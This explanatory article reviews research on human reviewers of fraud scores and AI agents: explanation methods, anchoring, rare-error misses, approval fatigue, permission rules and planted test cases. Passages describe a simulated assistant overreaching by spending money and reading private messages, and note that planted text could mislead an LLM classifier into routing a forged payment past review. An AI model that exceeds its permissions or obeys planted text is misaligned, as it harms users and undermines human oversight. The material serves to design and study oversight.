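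*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a model of this kind at OCBC, a Singaporean bank. It uses 280 features to look for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fraud only if the developers have calibrated the scores against what investigators later found.

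Feature attribution divides a score among the features that produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model uses two facts about the Arden Tools payment and gives these invented estimates:

| Facts given to the model | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Large amount only | 10% |
| New account only | 20% |
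| Both | 60% |

If the amount comes first, it adds 8 percentage points and the account then adds 50. If the account comes first, it adds 18 and the amount then adds 40. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

- amount: (8 + 40) ÷ 2 = 24 points
- new account: (50 + 18) ÷ 2 = 34 points

Adding 24 and 34 percentage points to the starting 2% gives the score of 60%. With 280 features there are far too many orders to try, so a version called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the decision trees to get the same averages quickly.

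LIME, another common method, makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the payment and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces those scores, and the weights are given as the reasons for the payment's score. The alterations are partly random, so the reasons can change from one run to the next.

The list doesn't show how factors interact, even when its arithmetic is right. In the example, 32 of the 58 added points arise only because the large amount and the new account occur together. SHAP splits those points equally between the two factors, so a reviewer who reads "+24" and "+34" can't see that the combination adds more than either factor alone.

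A model can also perform well in testing by relying on a pattern that wouldn't hold in real use. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) found such a pattern in PaySim, a widely used set of simulated mobile payments. The fall in the sender's balance matched the amount sent in 99.45% of fraudulent transactions but only 21.3% of legitimate ones, apparently because of how the simulator works. A model that relied on this pattern looked almost perfect. SHAP would have correctly listed the balance as a reason for the model's scores, but the pattern probably wouldn't help identify fraud at a real bank.

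### Three fraud analysts and seven screens

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, tested risk scores and explanations on real transactions from a large online retailer. The retailer's model scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system normally approved purchases below 500 and declined those above 617, and people reviewed the ones in between. About 15% of the reviewed purchases were fraudulent.

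Three professional analysts, the retailer's entire team for this work, could approve, decline or escalate each purchase. They split 500 purchases among themselves in each of seven conditions. The first condition showed only the transaction data, such as addresses, device details and the card's history. The second added the score. Three more added the six largest reasons according to TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another method for decision trees. The last two were placebos, one listing randomly chosen features as reasons and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the number of cents in the price.

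| Screen | Detection rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Accuracy | Dollar regret | Escalated | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 79 s |
| Score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 51 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 58 s |
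| Score and random reasons | 38.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant reasons | 29.9% | 9.5% | 81.2% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 62 s |

With the score, analysts declined fewer legitimate purchases, which explains the rise in accuracy. They caught almost exactly the same share of fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on signals the analysts would have noticed anyway.

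Most of the 28 seconds saved per purchase came from fewer escalations. The mean times include ten minutes for each escalated purchase, to cover a senior analyst's work, so the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 seconds. The analysts' own work took roughly 44 seconds per purchase without the score and 38 with it.

Fewer escalations may not always be an improvement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports two studies in which people working alone answered "I don't know" or similar 36% and 44% of the time, but almost never did so when they could consult an AI. Paying them for accuracy did not restore their willingness to suspend judgement. A payment reviewer who sees a risk score may likewise feel obliged to decide a case they should escalate.

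Adding explanations to the risk score brought no measurable gain. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower with each of the three real explanation methods than with the score alone. The evidence for this drop is weak, because each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases, and even with the three methods combined the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The evidence that explanations slowed review is stronger, at least for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter.

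The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score and 36% with LIME. Organised summaries of an agent's work also made people who missed errors more confident. The analysts could tell that something was wrong with the random and irrelevant reasons, which they rated much lower for quality, but they did not escalate more purchases.

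### Counting dollars instead of decisions

Accuracy is a poor measure here. If 15% of purchases are fraudulent, a reviewer who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in any condition of the experiment.

Dollar regret instead measures the revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

dollar regret = (3 × value of missed fraud + 0.8 × value of wrongly declined sales) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

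The weights are estimates based on the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts. Missed fraud costs three times the purchase price because the retailer loses the goods, pays charges to the card company and may attract more thieves. A wrongly declined customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning. Future purchases are worth about three times the current one, so the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. The 4 in the denominator is the value of the current purchase (1) plus that of future purchases (3).

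Suppose an analyst reviews nine legitimate purchases of $100 each and a fraudulent one of $1,000. An analyst who approves all ten is 90% accurate but has a dollar regret of 3,000 ÷ 3,600, or 83%. One who declines the fraudulent purchase and three legitimate ones is only 70% accurate, but has a dollar regret of 240 ÷ 3,600, or about 7%.

In the experiment, too, analysts with LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest dollar regret, because they approved more of everything. None of the differences in regret was statistically significant, even when Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other plausible weights.

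A company that pays suppliers needs its own weights. With the costs assumed earlier, missing one $480,000 theft would cost as much as delaying 480 legitimate payments.

### Why an earlier experiment looked different

The same three analysts had taken part in a smaller experiment for the same retailer. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave them samples in which half the purchases were fraudulent. Accuracy was 62% with data only, 51% with the score, and 57–60% with the score and explanations. Explanations therefore seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost when the score was shown. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it wasn't.

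The artificial fraud rate accounts for part of the contrast. Analysts who are used to mostly legitimate purchases will approve most of what they see, which leads to many errors when half the purchases are fraudulent. If they had made errors at the same rates in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78–80% with explanations. Explanations would then have given higher accuracy than data alone, but the score alone would still have given the lowest, so the fraud rate can't explain that result.

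Chance may explain some of it, since only 200 purchases were in the score condition. The earlier experiment also had no option to escalate, which forced analysts to guess on the hardest cases. By the second experiment, the analysts had more practice with both scores and explanations.

Practice is also a problem within the second experiment, because the analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations. Some of the improvement with the score could have come from familiarity with the task. The placebos came last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore the list of reasons. Three experts also can't represent all fraud analysts. The results are good evidence against assuming that reasons help, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

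### Explanations written by language models

Many people find a list of numerical contributions hard to read, so companies have begun to turn it into prose. OCBC sends the ten largest SHAP contributions to a language model, which writes a short explanation for the analyst. OCBC instructs the model to mention nothing beyond those ten features.

After OCBC introduced the system, the share of alerts that analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61% to 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. But the bank had replaced fixed rules with a much better model, which could explain the whole improvement. The analysts also saw the written explanations before confirming anything, so a persuasive explanation could have raised the confirmation rate. The evidence that the explanations helped is that analysts said the text reduced their mental effort.

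Direct tests in fraud work are rare. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, and only three included evidence from human users. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) reports that AI-written help made younger participants better at recognising scam messages. The comparison group had no AI help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer.

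Experiments on other tasks separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to predictions about income and reoffending did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

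An AI agent can also give a fluent explanation for a bad decision. Sharma gave evidence on 60 simulated transactions, half of them fraudulent, to an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model. The agent judged 39 correctly, while a simple rule that flagged every transaction with a risk score of at least 0.5 got 43 right. The agent departed from that rule in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, often with a coherent rationale.

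In one of those cases, a fraudulent transaction sent money to an account that had received transfers from nine senders. The agent called the risk score "the strongest piece of evidence" but concluded that the transaction was legitimate because it resembled a legitimate one in the records. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but a reviewer would still have trouble spotting the rest from the quality of the writing.

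People can also rely too little on advice. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes experiments in which auditors who felt that AI threatened their skills discounted high-quality AI-based advice. A company that only warns reviewers against trusting the automated system could make this under-reliance worse.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or check it by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On hard tasks, explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. When explanations were hard to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. They accepted fewer when a correct decision earned a larger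 bonus.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. People were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. With explanations, they recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, up from 27.5% but still less than half. The explanations helped partly because everything needed to check a logical argument is on the page, so a reader can follow each step and find the one that fails.

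A fraud analyst who reads "new account: +34" can confirm that the account is new but cannot check whether newness deserves 34 points, and neither fact establishes who owns the account. After the retailer's experiment, the analysts asked for reasons they could easily verify against other data. They also wanted to know how accurate similar reasons had been before.

Sources can make that checking easier. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so software that checks explanations for contradictions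 should highlight them instead of hiding them.

Explanations can also be trained for their effect on decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and without help they did no better than chance. Five ordinary kinds of explanation made them better at recognising human writing, but they still recognised less than half of the AI texts. The researchers then used records of human decisions to train a model to write more useful explanations. With these, people correctly identified 66.7% of human texts and 60.8% of AI texts (a d′ of about 0.7). A payments team would need many past decisions with known outcomes to try the same method.

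An explanation can show the reviewer what to check next, which a list of contributions doesn't. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system for money-laundering alerts that cites the evidence for its recommendation and identifies missing evidence that would change the recommendation. For the Arden Tools payment, the next check would be the call to the supplier.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

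Interfaces can also limit automation bias by making people consider the evidence before they see the machine's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which includes "cognitive forcing", from attempts to explain the system better.

The argument for having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation concerns anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models several ways of using AI advice. It assumes that people who see the recommendation first are drawn towards it, while those who work independently first are not. This assumption has some support from the breast-screening experiment, in which people missed fewer cancers when they saw the marks only after searching.

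People who make a first judgement on their own can still be swayed by the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a study in which pathologists made estimates from tissue images without help and then with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. The AI's influence appeared stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible when both estimates are about equally good, since averaging cancels some of the error. A reviewer deciding whether to send the $480,000 payment has no such middle option.

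*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, examines what happens when people change a first judgement. In the study, 200 people judged whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model. The researchers altered some of the model's inputs to make it err. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations, which made the advice seem more transparent.

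Perceived transparency was associated in two opposing ways with switches from a right answer to a wrong one. It was directly associated with fewer of these switches. But people who found the system more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and this was associated with more of them. There was no comparable effect on switches from wrong to right. Participants reported their trust and how responsible they held the system in a survey after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't establish that these attitudes caused the switches.

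A company can use the same measure if its system records a reviewer's provisional decision before revealing the score. The company can then count how often reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the score and how often they made a new one. Without the provisional decision, it can't distinguish an approval influenced by a misleadingly low score from any other approval.

### What to show for the supplier payment

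The model's two reasons for its 60% score can become facts that the reviewer can check:

| Model's reason | What the screen shows | Source to open |
|---|---|---|
| New account, +34 | The company has never paid account 2295 0417. All 24 earlier payments went to 4071 8263. | Record of completed payments |
| Large amount, +24 | $480,000 is 7.7 times the largest earlier payment to Arden Tools. | Record of completed payments |

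The reviewer needs these facts from the start. The score can wait until they have chosen to approve, hold or escalate the payment. It might then appear like this:

> **You chose to hold this payment. The model estimates a 60% chance that it is faulty.** Of the last 50 payments with similar scores, 31 were faulty. The score already factors in the amount and the new account, but not the purchase order or any call to the supplier.

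The last two sentences help keep the reviewer from counting the same evidence twice. A reviewer who is worried about the new account may treat a high score as independent confirmation, although the score is high largely because the account is new. The two sentences also help after the call, because if Arden Tools confirms its new account, the reviewer has strong evidence that was not included in the score.

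When the reviewer's provisional decision and the score disagree, the payment can go to the second approver. Sharma tried a similar rule, which escalated a case to a person when the agent disagreed with a fairly decisive score. It escalated only two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong about both. But Sharma designed the rule after seeing those cases, so it may work less well on new ones.

Withholding the score slows review, which may not be justified for small payments. The retailer's analysts worked faster when they saw the score from the start, and they caught about as much fraud as without it. A company could therefore show the score immediately for a $500 invoice and withhold it at first for payments large enough to need two approvals. It can still use the hidden score to rank the queue.

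Low scores need the same care as high ones. If the thief had asked for the usual $41,000, the model in the example might have scored the payment 20% instead of 60%. A reviewer who saw that number first could easily decide the payment was probably fine and skip the call to Arden Tools.

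## The number of requests and the rarity of errors

In several of the experiments described so far, at least half of the requests were faulty. A payments reviewer may see hundreds of sound requests between faulty ones. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Experiments with many faults therefore probably overestimate the share that reviewers catch in everyday work.

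### How rarity lowers the detection rate

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained professionals are also prone to missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at a hospital's breast-screening service, where about 0.3% of the X-rays normally showed cancer. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, raising the share with cancer to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

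The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. They did better even though this could have made them less careful.

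Targets can be much rarer than 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science reports the results in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence* describes a simulation in which people watched video from several security cameras.

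| Task | How often targets appeared | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the clinic | About 1% of cases | 30% |
| Radiologists in the laboratory | 50% of cases | 12% |
| Luggage game, rarest items | Less than 0.15% of the time | 73% |
| Luggage game, commoner items | More than 1% of the time | 8% |
| Security video, rare threats | Twice in two hours | About 45% |
| Security video, more frequent threats | More than twice in two hours | 25% |

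Miss rates also depend on how hard the target is to see, so a payments team can't use these figures to estimate its own miss rate. But within each task, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People needed much more evidence before they reported a rare target (Hedges' g = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items, d′, hardly changed (g = 0.13, with an interval that includes zero). Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the evidence needed, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

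In the earlier example, reviewers with the plain screen had a decision threshold of 1.28 and stopped 60% of faulty payments and 10% of legitimate ones. If the rarity of errors raised their threshold to 2 and d′ stayed the same, they would stop only 32% of faulty payments and 2.3% of legitimate ones. The red banner had the opposite effect.

People who search for rare targets may also stop looking sooner. A payments reviewer might notice a new bank account and dismiss it, or might approve the payment before reaching the line that shows the account.

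A reviewer who has seen nothing wrong for a month may come to doubt that any given request is faulty. That doubt is often sensible when faults are rare, but the reviewer may also neglect how much harm a fault could do.

Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold rose further when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A message such as "payment completed successfully" after every approval might have the same effect on reviewers, although these experiments didn't involve payments.

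### Rarity and tiredness

The rarity of errors can affect a reviewer's decision on the first request of the morning, before tiredness has built up. Tiredness does not explain the radiologists' results well, because they missed fewer cancers when they read 100 cases in one long session than in their normal work.

Older experiments on sustained attention asked people to watch for signals that soon disappeared, so a brief lapse could make them miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A pending payment also stays in view, so a distracted reviewer can look again.

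Distraction can still matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed results from 60 people who each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked people whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

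That would make boredom a larger cause than a raised threshold. However, people usually answer "absent" faster when targets are rare, while people whose minds had wandered answered more slowly, so mind wandering can't explain the whole pattern. A repetitive letter search may also be duller than reviewing payments.

Shorter sessions can reduce tiredness, but they don't make faults more common. American airport screeners spend at most 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine, though Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where that limit came from. A company can compare reviewers' detection rates at the start and end of a shift. A decline suggests tiredness, while a rate that is low from the start suggests that the cause is the rarity of faults or a poorly designed review screen.

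### Approval fatigue with AI agents

AI agents can ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reading them defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Approval fatigue differs from habituation to a warning's appearance because it can set in even if every prompt looks different.

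Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (answers could overlap). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. The respondents came largely from professional networks and online communities, so they may not be typical.

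Many people save their attention for requests that look risky, with 76.6% looking harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. This is reasonable, but it means that risky requests that look routine get the least scrutiny.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a published figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because the right approval rate depends on how many of the requests were faulty. Better evidence would be the share of harmful requests that users approve, and whether that share rises as they answer more prompts.

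Past approvals can be an unreliable guide for software that learns a user's preferences from them. Salerno and colleagues warn that users may click "allow" repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so the clicks alone shouldn't be taken to mean that they want such actions approved automatically.

### Standing rules instead of repeated questions

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to have people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two other designs. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases.

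The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages. Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approval of each action (34 people).** Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
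- **Automated review (44 people).** A language model had decided in advance which actions could run without approval. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

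| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every design. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

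Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. In total, 148 overreaching actions ran, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

It is unclear why they approved so many. People who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so a larger share of the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. But that can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already protected themselves, but the experiment didn't test this.

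Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. Those who answered 18 prompts approved a smaller share of the overreach than those who answered 10 or 11. But 18 prompts in under three minutes are probably too few to cause much fatigue, and overreach was common, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people review over a long day when faults are rare.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Standing rules led to 31 people being asked about a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them approved it, perhaps because they found it helpful. Excluding that action, people with standing rules still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% for those asked to approve each action. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among participants recruited before then, the two groups' blocking rates differed by 25 percentage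 points.

For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose the rule "ask". They could not have known when they set it that "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones. The categories were also so broad that a rule against spending money would have stopped the airport ride the user wanted.

A finance department can write narrower rules because it knows more about its payments. For Arden Tools, the rules could be:

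- **Allow** payments of up to $62,000 to account 4071 8263 that match an order and a delivery record.
- **Never** pay a new account until someone has called the supplier on a number already on file.
- **Ask** about everything else.

The first two rules settle decisions in advance. Before anyone adopts the third rule, the software could show how many of last month's payments that rule would have sent for review. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly advises tying each standing permission to a specific command, type of input or resource. It warns against open-ended permissions, which would effectively end human oversight of a whole class of actions.

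### Deciding what to send to review

A company can estimate whether reviewing one more request is worth the cost:

benefit = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·R − c

- **p** is the chance that the request is faulty, which for a group of similar requests is the base rate.
- **d** is the detection rate (not d′).
- **L** is the loss the company avoids by stopping a faulty request.
- **f** is the wrongful rejection rate.
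- **R** is the cost of stopping a legitimate request.
- **c** is the cost of the review itself, mainly the reviewer's time.

Suppose one in 1,000 payments of a certain kind is faulty (p = 0.001), reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones (d = 0.7), and each would cost L = $40,000. They wrongly stop 3% of legitimate payments (f = 0.03) at a cost of R = $200 each, and a review costs c = $15. Then:

benefit = $28 − $6 − $15 ≈ $7

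If the detection rate falls to 50%, the first term drops to $20 and the benefit to about −$1. For a $480,000 payment, the review would still be worth about $219. A mediocre check can therefore be worthwhile for large payments even if it would waste money on smaller ones.

Setting the benefit to zero gives the lowest base rate at which review pays for itself:

p = (f·R + c) ÷ (d·L + f·R)

With d = 0.7, this is about 0.075%, or one faulty payment in 1,330. With d = 0.5, it is about one in 950.

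The formula treats d as fixed, but sending more low-risk requests to reviewers makes faults rarer in their queue and may reduce d for every request in it. In an invented example, a company reviews 500 payments a month, of which 1% are faulty, and considers adding 4,500 more, of which 0.1% are faulty. The other values are the same as before. At d = 0.7, the additional reviews seem to be worth about $31,500 a month.

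But the share of faulty payments in the queue would fall from 1% to 0.19%. If this lowered the detection rate to 50%, reviewers would miss one more of the five faulty payments in the original group, costing $40,000. The new reviews would cost the company another $4,500. A higher threshold would probably also reduce wrongful rejections, but even if their rate, f, fell from 3% to 1%, the company would be about $24,500 worse off.

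Software has to decide which requests are risky enough to review. AWS recommends fixed rules for this, because a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be misled by the same planted text. If a forged letter causes the software to classify a payment as routine, no reviewer will see the payment.

### Queues and deadlines

Reviewers also need enough time to reach each request. Suppose 12 requests arrive every hour and one reviewer needs six minutes for each. The reviewer completes ten an hour, so the queue grows by two every hour. After two and a half hours, five requests are waiting and a new one waits 30 minutes.

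On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, a bank can hold a suspicious outgoing payment for only 30 minutes during the day and 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates a limited team of analysts reviewing these payments. In the simulation, a payment goes through if nobody reviews it in time, as the Brazilian rules require.

In a simulation that spread analysts' hours evenly across the day, 52% of alerts expired without review. Scheduling the same total hours to match the arrival of alerts cut this to 2%. If reviewers catch 70% of the faulty payments they see, and faulty payments expire as often as others, the team would stop 34% of faulty payments with the first schedule and 69% with the second, so changing the schedule could help more than improving the interface.

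The right number of requests to review also depends on the size of the team. Zeimarani and colleagues compared a fixed rule, which blocked the highest-scoring payments outright and sent the next group to analysts, with a rule that sent fewer payments for review as the queue grew. The fixed rule did better with a team of six, but not with a team of three. A company should therefore reconsider its limits when staff are on leave.

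Zeimarani and colleagues assumed the reviewers' accuracy rather than measuring it. Their simulated analysts refused 85% of fraudulent payments from hijacked accounts and 55% of payments that criminals had tricked customers into making. They also wrongly refused 3% of legitimate payments and took a median of six minutes per case. The simulation kept their accuracy the same regardless of how long the queue was or how rare fraud was. Real analysts may rush when a deadline is near, so the simulation is more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting how much fraud a team will catch.

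A supplier payment can usually wait, so it should stay on hold if nobody reviews it in time. If overdue payments were approved automatically, a thief could flood the queue with requests and wait for the deadline to pass. AWS suggests passing an overdue request to another reviewer.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The benefit formula includes a detection rate, which a company can't calculate without knowing how many faults its reviewers missed. To estimate the rate, it can plant requests it knows are faulty and count how many the reviewers stop.

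Airport security already tests screeners with fake threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

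For payments, the company could copy a genuine request and change the bank account, remove an approval, or split an invoice to avoid a limit. The payment system must not send money when a reviewer approves a planted request. The request should otherwise look real, because if reviewers can recognise the tests, the results won't measure how well they catch real errors.

Even a perfect score leaves considerable uncertainty. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

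(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a reviewer misses none of 30 planted errors, the upper bound on their miss rate is still about 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no misses. If a reviewer handles 40 requests a day and 1% are planted, 30 cases take 75 working days. Combining several reviewers' results is faster but can hide one who misses many errors.

Finding out whether review is worthwhile takes fewer cases than proving that reviewers are nearly perfect. In the $40,000 example, review became worthwhile somewhere between detection rates of 50% and 70%. If the true rate is 70%, about 47 planted cases give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 50%. The result applies only to the kinds of fault the company planted, and only if those are about as hard to spot as real ones.

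### How planted cases change behaviour

Planted cases make faults seem more common, which may improve detection. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a target letter that appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. Adding 50 searches with feedback, either scattered or in one block, increased the share of targets the students found in the ordinary searches. False alarms remained below 2.2%. When all the extra searches contained a target, the share of all searches with a target rose from 10% to 25%. A company that plants one faulty request in 100 should expect a smaller benefit, if any.

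Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners showed a similar improvement. They examined five sets of bags, and threats were frequent only in the fourth. They detected a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

Planting cases may also increase wrongful rejections. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. A company should therefore count wrongful rejections before and after it starts planting cases.

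Planted cases may also draw attention away from faults that don't resemble them. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people looked for either a T or an O. How much the planted searches helped people find each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in them. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned to look first at items resembling the usual planted target. If every planted payment has a changed bank account, reviewers may get better at spotting new accounts but no better at noticing a split invoice. The company should vary the faults and add new kinds as it learns of them.

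Because of these changes in behaviour, a detection rate measured in a month with many planted cases may not hold after the company stops planting them. A low, steady rate of planting avoids this problem because the reviewers work under the same conditions all year.

Reviewers who expect tests may also mistake a real theft for a test, or resent being tested and look for ways to spot the planted requests. The company should tell reviewers that it runs tests, but reveal each one only after the reviewer has decided. If a reviewer starts to call the supplier about a planted request, the software should reveal the test before the call goes through and count the fault as caught.

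Planted cases also don't replace a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve cancer detection over having two people examine each image. A company with two approvers may still want planted cases, because they can show whether the second approver catches what the first missed.
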